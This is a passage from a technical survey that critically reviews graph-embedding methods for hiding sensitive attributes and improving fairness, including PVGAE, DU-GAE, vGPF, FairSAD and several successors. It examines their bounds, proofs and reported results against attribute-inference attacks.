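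The defence may fully hide gender at Rochester from this attacker. The attacker's accuracy of 56.6 per cent is within the 50 to 61 per cent range that contains the majority baseline, although Hu and Song dropped people with missing attributes, which could shift that range slightly. The defence also lowered class-year accuracy by 5.4 points. The attacker's accuracy on marital status fell by only 4.3 points, and without a majority baseline it is unclear how much of the leak that removed.

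PVGAE beat DP-GCN in every row of the results table, by 0.4 to 2.6 points. Hu and Song replaced DP-GCN's classification loss with a link reconstruction loss to make the comparison fair, so these scores are not for the original method. They also reran APGE and two other defences, after tuning all the competing methods to similar utility. The table shows no spread across runs, which makes gaps of a point or so hard to trust.

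The weight β controls the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. As β rose from 0.1 to 100 at Yale, the attack's score on class year fell from 0.821 to 0.665, and status accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.840. The scores at 100 match PVGAE's figures in the table, so the main Yale result appears to use the largest weight that Hu and Song tried, and a larger one might have hidden more. At Rochester, the attack's score on gender fell from 0.696 to 0.569 over the same range. The smallest weight gave no protection there, since the attack scored 0.690 on undefended vectors.

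Hu and Song also varied the length of the released code, trying 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers. On the Rochester data, 32 worked best. They suggest that shorter codes have too little room for the graph's structure and that longer ones pick up noise.

### When few people disclose

Hu and Song then gave the model S for only 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of people. They compared PVGAE only with DP-GCN, on the grounds that the other defences need S for everyone. Utility hardly changed for either method. PVGAE's vectors were harder to attack at every level of disclosure, and on the Yale data its protection weakened only slightly as disclosure fell. The attack on class year against DP-GCN scored 0.686 when the model had all the labels and 0.731 when it had a tenth of them.

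Their explanation is that graph convolutional networks learn well from few labels. Ten per cent of the Yale dataset is still up to 860 people, whereas Kipf and Welling's classifier for Cora needed only 140 labelled papers. Class year is also easy to learn. An attribute with weaker homophily might need far more disclosed labels before the sensitive encoder became useful.

Hu and Song also did a run in which half the people had shared S and half had withheld it. The table compares how often the attack was right for each group.

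| | Shared S | Withheld S | Difference | Typical chance difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale, class year | 0.676 | 0.688 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Rochester, gender | 0.570 | 0.571 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Credit, marital status | 0.627 | 0.635 | 0.008 | 0.006 |

On all three networks, the people who kept S secret were slightly easier to attack. Hu and Song suggest that the sensitive encoder predicts S better for people whose labels it has seen, so the penalty can remove more of S from their vectors. The last column gives one standard error, assuming the attack covered everyone in the graph. If it covered only a fifth of them, the standard error would be more than twice as large. The gaps could therefore be due to chance, though they all point the same way and the explanation is plausible.

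If the effect is real, people who withhold the sensitive attribute get slightly less protection than people who disclose it. But *Counterfactual Fairness for Graph Neural Networks* notes that people who publish a sensitive attribute remain exposed. That paper also starts from partial disclosure, and trains an estimator to supply the missing values of S. PVGAE's sensitive encoder does much the same. To protect Anna, who withheld her gender, the owner first has to infer it, and then holds a code from which anyone with the decoder can read the guess. A breach of Z_s would undo the protection for people who never disclosed anything.

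Hu and Song's experiment varies how many people disclose S, but in real networks disclosure may also depend on S or on something related to it. In the survey's example, every labelled person is a man, so a sensitive encoder trained on their ages could easily miss the features that indicate women's ages, and the released code could then keep those features.

### Later work that splits the code

Ma, Li and colleagues also separate private from non-private information in *Privacy-preserving graph publishing with disentangled variational information bottleneck*, but they do so to publish an anonymised graph instead of vectors.

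*Enhancing Fairness in Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection through Disentanglement* (2024) uses two codes to find unusual nodes without relying on a sensitive attribute S. A graph convolutional network produces the code that should be free of S, and an extra layer produces the sensitive one. The method requires the codes to be conditionally independent given the features and the links, but this condition is as weak as PVGAE's penalty for one person. The extra layer adds no random noise, so the features and links completely determine the sensitive code. Given them, the sensitive code is a constant, which is independent of everything. The condition would hold even if the other code were an exact copy, so some other part of the training has to separate the codes.

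*Dynamic Node Privacy Feature Decoupling Graph Autoencoder Based on Attention Mechanism* (*Applied Sciences*, 2025) is a direct successor to PVGAE. Its method, DU-GAE, trains two separate autoencoders in turn, one for privacy and one for utility, freezing each while the other learns. The two methods penalise different sets of people and measure dependence differently.

The privacy autoencoder has an attention layer that rebuilds each person's sensitive code as a weighted mixture of everyone's codes. The weights form a table with a row and a column for each person. The sum of a person's column measures how much that person's code helps to predict S for others. DU-GAE ranks people by this sum and applies its penalty only to the top group, on the reasoning that hiding everyone equally loses utility unnecessarily. The table grows with the square of the number of people, so the 30,000 credit-card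 customers need 900 million weights.

The penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(R K_x R K_s)$$

K_x holds the similarity between the released codes of each pair of the n chosen people, K_s holds the same for the sensitive codes, R subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal of the resulting matrix. Dividing HSIC by a scale factor gives the CKA that Zhou and colleagues penalise in their defence for links. With some similarity functions, HSIC is zero only if the codes are independent, whatever their distribution. The paper derives its similarities from inner products, and with plain inner products HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between every coordinate of one code and every coordinate of the other. This detects the reversed copy and the quarter turn, both of which can satisfy a penalty on the sum. It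 does not detect the dependence in the example of three class years with codes of −1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, because their covariance is zero.

At Rochester, DU-GAE predicted class year with 0.865 accuracy and held the attack on gender to 0.575. PVGAE's own paper reports 0.828 and 0.566, so on published figures DU-GAE predicted class year more accurately but did not improve privacy. Its link AUC was 0.912 at Rochester and 0.859 at Yale, compared with PVGAE's published 0.916 and 0.841. The DU-GAE paper claims larger advantages from its own reruns of PVGAE, but it also reports that both of its attackers scored 0.075 on PVGAE's vectors, which is almost certainly a misprint.

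The sensitivity tests cast doubt on whether the penalty is what hides S. Varying the share of penalised people from 10 to 90 per cent changed the attack's score on marital status by at most 0.021. The paper takes this as a sign that a few important people carry most of the private information, but the same result would appear if the penalty did little and something else, such as the noise in a variational code, hid S. A run without the penalty would separate these explanations, but the tests vary only the share of penalised people and the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention layer). Going from one head to eight raised class-year accuracy at Rochester from 0.811 to 0.861, a larger difference than DU-GAE's 3.7-point lead over PVGAE's published score.

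## The graph privacy funnel: a variational bound that needs no attacker

PVGAE trains no attacker, but its penalty doesn't bound the leak, I(S;Z). Researchers working on tables and images had already derived an upper bound on I(S;Z) that a variational autoencoder can lower directly. Lin, Lan and Cao extended it to graphs in *Graph Privacy Funnel* and named their method vGPF.

### The privacy funnel

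Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, considered a user who wants to share data X with an analyst but keep a related attribute S private. The user releases Z, an altered version of X, and chooses the rule for altering it that solves

$$\min_{p(z|x)} I(S;Z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(X;Z)\ge R$$

R sets how much the analyst must still learn about X. Suppose X is a student's sports team and S is gender. There are four equally common teams, women's rugby, men's rugby, women's rowing and men's rowing, so the team carries 2 bits. Releasing only the sport gives the analyst 1 bit about the team and nothing about gender. Releasing only "women's team" or "men's team" also gives 1 bit, but all of it is gender. Both rules satisfy R = 1, but only the first keeps gender private.

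Makhdoumi and colleagues' algorithm starts by releasing X unchanged, then repeatedly makes the merger of two values that lowers I(S;Z) the most, as long as I(X;Z) stays at or above R. The problem isn't convex, so the result is only locally optimal. They also ran the algorithm in reverse on US census records, to find how much a poorly chosen rule could leak while disclosing the same amount about X.

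They justify mutual information as the measure of leakage with a theorem about attackers. If an attacker's loss on a guess never exceeds L in absolute value, seeing Z lowers the expected loss by at most 2√2·L·√I(S;Z), with I in nats. This bound is loose. For an attacker whose loss counts wrong guesses, L is 1, so the bound allows a leak of 0.01 nats to raise accuracy by up to 28 percentage points. A more direct use of Pinsker's inequality, on which the theorem also relies, lowers this to 7 points.

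The original funnel also counts information about S as useful disclosure, since S is related to X. *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2020) shows that if the owner minimises I(S;Z) − αI(X;Z) with α = 1, each leaked bit of S adds equally to the privacy penalty and the utility reward, so the optimum can contain any amount of S. Its conditional funnel instead requires I(X;Z|S) ≥ r, so only information about X that S doesn't already supply counts as utility.

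### An upper bound on the leak

If the encoder computes Z from X alone, S can't tell us anything more about Z once X is known. Splitting the information that X and S together share with Z in two ways then gives

$$I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(S;Z) = I(X;Z) - I(X;Z|S)$$

So the leak is everything Z contains about the data, minus what it contains beyond S. A network can bound both terms. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derived the result, which in its simplest form is

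$$I(S;Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\left[q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log r(x|z,s)\right] - H(X|S)$$

The KL term is the variational autoencoder's usual penalty, an upper bound on I(X;Z). The middle term is the loss of a decoder r that rebuilds the data from Z and S. H(X|S) doesn't depend on the model, so it doesn't affect training.

The table gives the difference for the sports teams in bits. In the last row, the decoder assigns the right team a probability of only 0.8.

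| Released | Information about the team | Part the decoder recovers beyond gender | Estimated leak | True leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sport | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Team | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sport, poor decoder | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |

The variational bound is an upper bound, so it can't fall below the leak, and a poor decoder makes the leak look larger than it is. Wang and colleagues' method relies on an attacker, and a poor attacker makes the leak look smaller.

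Moyer and colleagues compared their method with an adversarial one on the Adult census data, where the attribute to hide was gender and always guessing the more common gender is right 67.5 per cent of the time. The attacker trained alongside the adversarial encoder had failed, but a new attacker was right 88.8 per cent of the time on that encoder's codes. The codes from Moyer and colleagues' method leaked less, but a new attacker was still right 77.6 per cent of the time, ten points above the baseline. Useful predictions were about equally accurate with the two methods (83 and 84 per cent).

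That result is compatible with the bound, because nobody can compute the bound's value for a real dataset, where H(X|S) is unknown. An owner can watch the loss fall but can't tell how many bits of leakage remain. Gradient descent may also stop at a poor solution, and Gaussian encoders and priors restrict which solutions it can reach.

### What the bound costs

The training loss penalizes every bit in Z and offsets that penalty only for the bits the decoder can use. If the decoder is weak, the loss penalizes harmless information as much as sensitive information, and the encoder drops both.

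A cruder bound leaves out the decoder and limits the total information in the code. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) shows that this bound exceeds the leak by at least I(X;Z|S), the information a useful representation needs. In its experiments, the bound still effectively limited what the codes revealed.

A mismatched prior adds to the looseness, because a fixed standard normal charges the encoder for having codes of any other shape.

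### Where the adversarial and variational routes meet

APGE's disentangling part also gives the decoder S and requires the codes to match a prior. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that an ordinary variational autoencoder produces private representations once its decoder takes S as an input.

APGE's Gaussian discriminator enforces only part of the KL penalty, so the encoder can still give each class year its own slice of the Gaussian. The full KL penalty on a stochastic encoder would penalise this. Replacing the discriminator with the KL term would be a small code change, and it would give a plausible design a variational bound.

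The encoder should not read S. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues compared their method with two variational methods whose encoders do, using records of criminal defendants. The baseline accuracy for guessing whether a defendant is African American was 51 per cent. Linear attackers scored between 45 and 62 per cent on the two rivals' codes, but random forests scored 96 to 100. On codes from their own method, random forests scored 52 to 56. They attribute the gap to the encoder's input, since an encoder that sees S can store information about it that X doesn't contain.

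### vGPF step by step

Lin and colleagues imagine a model in two halves. The data owner runs the encoder, and a client runs the prediction network on the vectors it receives. The client is also the attacker, and knows S for some of the nodes. With D for the links and non-sensitive features together, and Y for the task, such as film ratings, they minimise

$$I(S;Z) + I(D;Z|S,Y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad I(Y;Z|S)\ge \upsilon$$

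The second term is information that serves neither the task nor the attacker. By the identity above, this is equivalent to minimising I(D;Z) − βI(Y;Z|S), where β = υ + 1 once υ becomes a weight. One training step runs as follows:

1. The encoder reads D and outputs μ and σ for each node, as in any variational graph autoencoder.
2. The model draws noise ε from a standard normal distribution and sets z = μ + σε. Because the randomness sits in ε, the gradient can pass through z to μ and σ, which it couldn't do if the model simply sampled z. This is the reparameterisation trick.
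3. The decoder receives z with S appended and predicts Y.
4. The loss adds the decoder's cross-entropy to the KL divergence between each node's distribution and the prior, and one update changes both networks.

The prior is a mixture of Gaussians with learned weights, means and variances, which should make the bound tighter than a fixed prior would.

The published proof of the decoder's bound puts a plus sign before a term that has a minus sign in the inequality it cites, then drops that term as harmless. The conclusion still holds because, with the true label frequencies in the denominator, the dropped term equals one and cancels another term.

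A bigger discrepancy is that β multiplies the task term in the derivation, where it is at least 1, but must multiply the KL term in the experiments, where it rises from 0 in small steps and increasing it improves privacy. Below, "compression weight" means β as used in the experiments.

An unsupervised version uses the decoder to rebuild the graph from Z and S. It is Kipf and Welling's variational autoencoder with APGE's decoder, and an owner would want it when publishing vectors for unknown uses. Lin and colleagues derive it but don't test it, arguing that utility is hard to guarantee without a known task.

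### What changes on a graph

The funnel for tables treats people as independent draws. On a graph, Anna's vector also depends on Ben's features and links. Lin and colleagues assume that a node's vector depends only on the neighbourhood within as many hops as the network has layers, and they also treat different nodes' vectors as independent.

The second step is a strong assumption. At Yale, a student with 95 friends who each have 94 other friends has about 8,900 friends of friends, counting repeats, in a network of 8,578 people. With two layers, many pairs of students would have largely the same neighbourhood.

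The identity still holds if D is the whole graph and S is everyone's attribute. But the decoder receives only the attributes of the nodes whose link or rating it is predicting, and the training treats each node as a separate example. This setup best controls how much Anna's vector reveals about Anna. It controls less well what an attacker can learn by combining her friends' vectors, though the KL term penalises any information that Ben's vector stores about his friends.

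The bound covers one noisy draw per person, so the owner should draw once and keep the result. Suppose gender shifts one coordinate's mean to +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1. The KL penalty is only 0.005 nats, and an attacker can guess gender from one draw with 54 per cent accuracy. If the owner releases the means instead, the attacker is right every time. If the client can ask repeatedly and gets fresh noise each time, averaging 100 answers gives 84 per cent accuracy. Averaging 100 friends' vectors would do the same if each carried the same faint trace of Anna's gender, with independent noise. Lin and colleagues let the client query for vectors but don't specify what a repeated query returns.

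### Results on film ratings

The main test repeats GAL's on Movielens-1M, with new attackers trained on the finished vectors and five runs per setting. It also uses GAL's measures, which are rating error, AUC for the gender attack and macro-F1 for the other two attacks.

| | Gender: error | Gender: attack | Age: error | Age: attack | Occupation: error | Occupation: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
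| No defence | 0.870 | 0.753 | 0.870 | 0.192 | 0.870 | 0.048 |
| Bose and Hamilton's filters | 0.927 | 0.524 | 0.988 | 0.112 | 0.904 | 0.039 |
| GAL, total variation | 0.928 | 0.585 | 0.876 | 0.110 | 0.983 | 0.018 |
| GAL, Wasserstein | 0.981 | 0.501 | 1.213 | 0.095 | 0.911 | 0.018 |
| vGPF | 0.905 | 0.499 | 0.871 | 0.086 | 0.904 | 0.015 |

vGPF brings all three attacks to about chance, given baselines of roughly 0.08 for age and 0.01 for occupation, and raises the rating error by 4 per cent at most. GAL needed a 14 per cent increase to hide gender alone in its own paper.

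Some of that lead may come from how the comparison was set up. The Wasserstein run that hid age has an error of 1.213, which is worse than predicting the average rating every time, so it is not a useful baseline. The filters' occupation result uses a weight of 1 on the attackers, while Bose and Hamilton's default was 1,000. On occupation, vGPF beats GAL's better variant by only 0.007 in error and 0.003 in the attack. The attackers also look weaker than GAL's. On undefended vectors they scored 0.192 for age and 0.048 for occupation, against about 0.29 and 0.08 in Liao and colleagues' tests.

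The utility figures are also doubtful, because vGPF's decoder receives each user's true gender or age, which a client wouldn't have. The paper's diagram of the finished system shows a prediction network that takes only Z, but the appendix doesn't describe training one, so the errors in the table probably come from the decoder that receives S. That would explain how vGPF could hide age with almost no loss of utility even though Lin and colleagues call age highly correlated with the ratings.

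*Graph Privacy Funnel* presents stability as an advantage of vGPF over adversarial training. In the gender experiment, the standard deviation of the rating error across runs was 0.003 for vGPF, 0.016 for GAL with total variation and 0.082 for GAL with Wasserstein. But it was only 0.004 for the filters, which also train against simulated attackers. The results therefore show that GAL was unstable in this experiment, but not that adversarial training is unstable in general.

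Appending all three attributes to the decoder's input hides them together. This fits the theory, because a limit on what the vectors reveal about the combination also limits what they reveal about each attribute. Lin and colleagues found that this generally gave a better trade-off than the filters did. They also tried attacks using the vectors of nodes up to 32 links from the target, and found that the target's own vector and its direct neighbour's revealed the most.

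### Citation networks and knowledge graphs

For Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the task is to predict citations, and the private attribute is a paper's subject. The attacker is a single message-passing layer, so it combines neighbours' vectors, as a real attacker who had the links could. Each cell gives the AUC for link prediction, then the macro-F1 of the attack.

| Network and encoder | No defence | Compression weight 0.0001 | Compression weight 0.1 |
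|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, ChebNet | 0.918, 0.759 | 0.937, 0.620 | 0.873, 0.315 |
| Cora, GCN | 0.921, 0.763 | 0.930, 0.700 | 0.885, 0.348 |
| CiteSeer, ChebNet | 0.884, 0.554 | 0.925, 0.473 | 0.828, 0.225 |
| CiteSeer, GCN | 0.902, 0.616 | 0.917, 0.556 | 0.853, 0.279 |
| PubMed, ChebNet | 0.931, 0.783 | 0.926, 0.638 | 0.867, 0.524 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.964, 0.773 | 0.948, 0.639 | 0.905, 0.399 |

On Cora and CiteSeer, a weak defence improved link prediction, probably again because the defended decoder receives the subjects and the undefended one doesn't. On Cora, the true subjects alone predict links with an AUC of 0.815, so the AUC of 0.873 with the subjects supplied may be a poor measure of what the vectors contribute.

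At the strongest setting the attack still beats a constant guess, which would score below 0.15 on Cora, 0.17 on CiteSeer and 0.34 on PubMed. If the decoder made full use of the subject, the encoder would have little reason to store it at any weight. But the decoder for these networks is an inner product. If it appends the label as APGE's does, a shared subject multiplies the odds of a link by about 2.7, while the real factor for Cora is about 19, based on Zhou and colleagues' figures. The vectors have to supply the remaining factor of seven, which reveals the subject.

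Lin and colleagues also used a neural network to estimate I(S;Z) on Cora. Their plotted estimates fall as the weight rises, on an axis running from 2.2 to 2.6. These estimates don't support a claim of strong protection. Seven subjects can carry at most 2.8 bits, or 1.95 nats, so the estimates are impossible if the plot is in nats. If it is in bits, the vectors kept most of the information about the subject even at the highest weight.

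vGPF did much worse on two knowledge graphs, with three runs each. The measure of utility there is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the correct answer. On WN18RR, hiding what appears to be the part of speech lowered the attack only from 0.754 to 0.693 at the largest weight, while the reciprocal rank fell from 0.462 to 0.133. On FB15K-237 the attack on entity types fell from 0.675 to about 0.51, but its standard deviation across runs was 0.10 to 0.12, compared with 0.003 without the defence. So removing the attacker didn't remove the instability.

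### Publishing a graph, and camouflage

Two other methods apply variational models to related problems. Ma and colleagues anonymise graphs with a variational information bottleneck, which compresses the input while keeping the information needed for a chosen purpose. Their model applies low-dimensional perturbations, and the owner can set their strength for each node, which suits a network where some people want more privacy than others. They report that the published graphs resisted attacks on both links and attributes on three real networks, including attacks that use graph neural networks. Resisting those attacks matters because anyone who holds a published graph can train a graph neural network on it.

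*Camouflaged Variational Graph AutoEncoder Against Attribute Inference Attacks for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies recommenders that transfer what they learn about a user from one service to another, such as from films to books. Its model combines a variational autoencoder with graph convolutions, and a protection module mixes camouflaged attribute information into the information passed between services.

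Camouflage disguises the sensitive attribute instead of removing it. If the disguise is consistent, an attacker with some true labels can learn to reverse it, which is also the flaw in APGE's purging loss. The disguise has to vary unpredictably from person to person for the mutual information to fall.

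## Disentangling for fairness, and whether it hides the attribute

Much of the recent work on disentangled graph embeddings aims for equal treatment, for example that a bank's model approves women as often as men, rather than for keeping S secret. These methods use the same kinds of tools as privacy defences, such as separate components, simulated attackers and penalties on S, so an owner might be tempted to use one to protect privacy.

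### Equal rates and hidden attributes

Researchers usually measure fairness with two gaps. The statistical parity gap, also called the demographic parity gap, is the difference in how often the two groups get positive decisions (ŷ = 1). The equal opportunity gap is the same difference, but only among people who merit a positive decision (y = 1).

$$\Delta_{SP} = |r_1 - r_0|, \qquad r_s = P(\hat y=1\,|\,S=s)$$

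$$\Delta_{EO} = |t_1 - t_0|, \qquad t_s = P(\hat y=1\,|\,S=s,\,y=1)$$

Here s is 0 for one group and 1 for the other.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay it.

| Lender's rule | Men approved | Women approved | Parity gap | Opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 60 | 40 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Approve 50 of each, repayers first | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.17 |
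| Approve everyone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The opportunity gap of 0.17 arises because the lender approves all 40 women who would repay but only 50 of the 60 men.

The parity gap sets a minimum for the leak. A decision computed from the vectors is itself a classifier on them, so an attacker could use it to guess S. Its advantage, as Liao and colleagues define the term, would be exactly the parity gap, and the best attacker does at least as well:

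$$\Delta_{SP} \le \mathrm{Adv}$$

A large parity gap therefore proves that the vectors leak, but a small one doesn't prove that they hide the attribute, because an attacker can use any other function of the vectors. Suppose each vector has two numbers, a credit score unrelated to gender and a code that is +1 for women and −1 for men. A model that uses only the score has a parity gap of zero, but anyone with the vectors can read the gender from the code.

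Hiding S completely, on the other hand, does force equal rates. If the vectors have the same distribution in both groups, any decision computed from them alone has the same rate in both:

$$P(\hat y=1|S=1) = \int P(\hat y=1|z)\,p(z|S=1)\,dz = \int P(\hat y=1|z)\,p(z|S=0)\,dz = P(\hat y=1|S=0)$$

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, use this step to prove that training against a perfect attacker equalises the rates. They call the two optima equivalent, but the proof works in only one direction, as the two-number example shows. Hiding S also does not close the opportunity gap. If the lender who approves 50 of each gender releases only its decisions, those decisions carry no information about gender, but the gap is still 0.17.

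A change can make a model look fairer while its embeddings leak more about S. The same paper shows that averaging over a mixed neighbourhood narrows the difference between the groups' mean features, and links this to fairer predictions. But averaging also cancels noise, so S can become easier to infer, as in the earlier message-passing example.

### How FairSAD separates S and weakens it

Fairness methods that remove everything related to S also remove information that the task needs. *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces FairSAD to avoid this loss. FairSAD collects the S-related information in one component and then reduces that component's influence. It works in four steps.

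1. A small network reads the features of two linked people and divides the link among four channels. Each channel stands for a possible reason for the link, and the four weights add up to 1.
2. Each channel runs its own message passing, using its own link weights, and outputs four numbers scaled to unit length. The four channels together give a vector of 16 numbers.
3. Two penalties keep the channels distinct. One is distance correlation, a measure of dependence that is zero only for independent variables. The other is the loss of a classifier that tries to tell which channel a code came from.
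4. A learned mask multiplies each of the 16 columns by its own value. The mask's loss is the sum of the absolute covariances between S and the masked columns, so it favours low values for columns that vary with S.

The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(L_{\text{distance}} + L_{\text{channel}}) + \beta\,L_{\text{mask}}$$

Independent channels can each carry information about S, so Zhu and colleagues are wrong to argue that at most one of them can be related to it. For example, if S is 1 only when two independent coin tosses both land heads, each toss is informative about S.

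The distance penalty also fails to detect some cases where one channel copies another. The formula in the paper's appendix compares channels position by position, the first number in one with the first number in the other, and so on. If one channel contains four independent values of +½ or −½, and another contains the same four values shifted by one place, the numbers in each compared pair are independent even though the second channel is a complete copy of the first.

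The mask is the weakest point for privacy. Multiplying a column by 0.01 removes no information, because an attacker can multiply it by 100 to recover the original. Only a mask value of exactly zero removes the column. Covariance also misses nonlinear dependence, as with the three class years, so a column can have zero covariance with S and still reveal it. Zhu and colleagues say they aim to minimise the influence of S on the model's output without eliminating S.

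### FairSAD's results

The tests used five graphs, with S in parentheses: 1,000 clients of a German bank (gender), 18,876 defendants on bail (race), 30,000 credit-card customers (age) and Pokec users in two provinces (region). The plain model is a one-layer graph convolutional network. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Graph | AUC, plain → FairSAD | Parity gap, plain → FairSAD | Opportunity gap, plain → FairSAD |
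|---|---|---|---|
| German | 65.90 → 70.39 | 36.29 → 0.25 | 31.35 → 0.02 |
| Bail | 87.13 → 88.53 | 9.18 → 2.97 | 4.43 → 2.30 |
| Credit | 70.71 → 72.09 | 10.19 → 2.50 | 9.48 → 1.19 |
| Pokec-z | 76.42 → 76.33 | 3.91 → 0.97 | 4.59 → 1.40 |
| Pokec-n | 73.87 → 73.74 | 2.83 → 1.88 | 3.66 → 2.95 |

FairSAD narrowed every gap with almost no loss of AUC. The improvement on Pokec-n could be due to chance, since FairSAD's parity gap there had a standard deviation of 1.52 across runs.

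Separating S was not always what narrowed the gap. On Credit, the mask alone gave a parity gap of 2.44, about the same as the full method. On Pokec-z, the separate channels alone gave 4.16, slightly worse than the plain network. On Pokec-n, the channels alone gave a smaller gap (2.46) than the mask alone (5.79).

Zhu and colleagues did not attack the vectors. The parity gap of 0.25 points on the German graph means that someone who saw only the model's decisions could hardly guess a client's gender, but it doesn't measure what someone could infer from the 16 numbers in the client's vector.

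### Masking features that start to leak

FairVGNN, proposed by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, masks input features. Message passing changes which features reveal S. On the German graph, one feature unrelated to gender became highly correlated with it after propagation. Masking the four features whose correlation with gender was highest before propagation cut a graph convolutional network's parity gap from 35.2 points to 11.4, and masking the four whose correlation was highest after propagation cut it to 8.3. FairVGNN learns a masking probability for each feature by training against a simulated attacker, to push the attacker's output to 0.5. It also limits the encoder's weights on the features it masks most often. With FairVGNN, the parity gap fell to 1.7 points on German but only from 7.4 to 6.5 on Bail. The simulated attacker is a single linear layer, and the main comparison reports accuracy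 and the two gaps but includes no attack on the finished vectors.

### Three successors

*Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (Lee, Shin and Kim, 2024) presents DAB-GNN, which separates bias by its source. One network passes messages between people with similar features, and another uses the real links but starts from random features. A third part captures the interaction between the two by combining their outputs in a small network and then subtracting both outputs from the result. The training loss pushes the three parts apart and reduces the Wasserstein distance between the groups within each part.

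DAB-GNN then joins all three parts into the final vector, whereas Private Variational Graph Autoencoders withhold the sensitive part. Matching the groups within each part doesn't guarantee that they match across the whole vector, because two parts can reveal S together when neither does alone, like the coin tosses in the earlier example. On the bail data, DAB-GNN had a parity gap of 0.73 points, compared with 8.13 for a plain three-layer network, and an AUC of 93.4, compared with 86.8. The paper reports no attack. Its plot of the vectors shows three distinct clusters, but the points are coloured by part, not by S, so the plot can't show whether S is still readable.

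*Learning Fair Graph Representations with Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a privacy objective. Its method, FairMIB, encodes three views of the graph: the features without links, the links without features, and the features after they have spread along the links. A contrastive loss draws each person's three codes together. The rest of the objective is the conditional bottleneck that vGPF is based on, including the term I(S;Z) and a decoder that receives S.

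Two details weaken it as a privacy method. Liu and colleagues recommend a weight between 0.001 and 0.00001 on the compression term, so a nat of information in the code adds at most 0.001 to the loss. The spreading step also puts S into the data. It estimates the probability e that S = 1 given a person's features, then multiplies those features by 1/e if S is 1 and by 1/(1 − e) if S is 0. At e = 0.8 the factors are 1.25 and 5, so the size of the scaled features depends on the person's true S, even if the owner had deleted the S column. The main experiments measure accuracy, F1, AUC and the two gaps, and don't include an attack.

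*Towards Fair Graph Prompting* (Yang, Fu and Li, 2025) adapts a pretrained graph network without changing its weights. Its method, ADPrompt, learns two kinds of prompt, which are small adjustments to what the network processes. Attribute prompts multiply each of a person's features by a number between 0 and 1, and structure prompts add a vector to each message along a link. ADPrompt trains both against a linear attacker, using the same objective as APGE's purging.

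With one type of pretraining on Pokec-n, ADPrompt reached 76.1 per cent accuracy with a parity gap of 0.58 points, compared with 70.4 per cent and 3.84 points for training only a classifier. The main comparison again reports accuracy and the gaps but doesn't test a new attacker. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that the adjusted features contain no more information about S than the original ones. That is true of any function of the features, including one that leaves them unchanged, so it doesn't show that the prompts remove any of that information. Anyone who has the frozen network and the graph can also still compute the unadjusted vectors.

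### Small gaps from near-constant decisions

A model that gives everyone a positive decision has no gaps between groups, whatever its vectors contain. Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *FairGSE* that several fairness methods come close to doing this on the Credit graph, where 78 per cent of customers have the positive label. They measured the false positive rate, the share of people with the negative label whom the model classifies as positive. The other columns come from each method's own paper, except that the plain network's figures are all from Ye and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

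| Credit graph | F1 | Accuracy | Parity gap | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.0 | 75.7 | 14.6 | 46.0 |
| Positive for everyone | 87.6 | 78 | 0 | 100 |
| FairSAD | 87.4 | not reported | 2.5 | not tested |
| FairVGNN | 87.1 | 78.0 | 5.0 | 90.7 |
| DAB-GNN | 87.4 | 78.2 | 0.4 | 78.4 |
| FairMIB | 87.8 | 78.6 | 0.4 | not tested |

All four fairness methods have almost the same F1 as giving every node the same label. This also seems to happen on the German graph, where 70 per cent of clients have good credit and predicting good credit for everyone gives an F1 of 82.4. FairSAD scored 82.3 and FairMIB 82.5.

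The models still rank customers usefully on Credit, even though they place most of them above the threshold. Their AUC is between 71 and 73, against 50 for a constant answer. The scores they give customers could differ by group. If men scored between 0.6 and 0.7 and women between 0.8 and 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 would approve everybody and leave no gap in approval rates, but the scores would reveal each person's gender.

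FairGSE, Ye and colleagues' own method, reweights links so that more information passes between groups. On Credit it had a false positive rate of 41.5 per cent and a parity gap of 5.1 points. Ye and colleagues also derive a limit on I(S;Z) from the links alone, which can't be right in general because the features may contain S. From that limit they derive another on the opportunity gap. The lender who approves 50 of each is a counterexample to this second limit, because its decisions contain no information about gender but its opportunity gap is 0.17.

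### Borrowing these methods for privacy

It is still reasonable to try these methods for hiding S. An owner could delete the FairSAD channel most related to S, instead of scaling it down, and then attack what remains. FairVGNN's finding helps anyone who deletes proxies by hand, because the features to delete are those that correlate with S after message passing. ADPrompt suits an owner who can't retrain a large model, since it took about 30 seconds on Pokec-n's 66,569 users. The parity gap can also reveal a leak before anyone trains an attacker. For example, a plain network's 36-point gap on the German graph is enough to show that its vectors leak gender.

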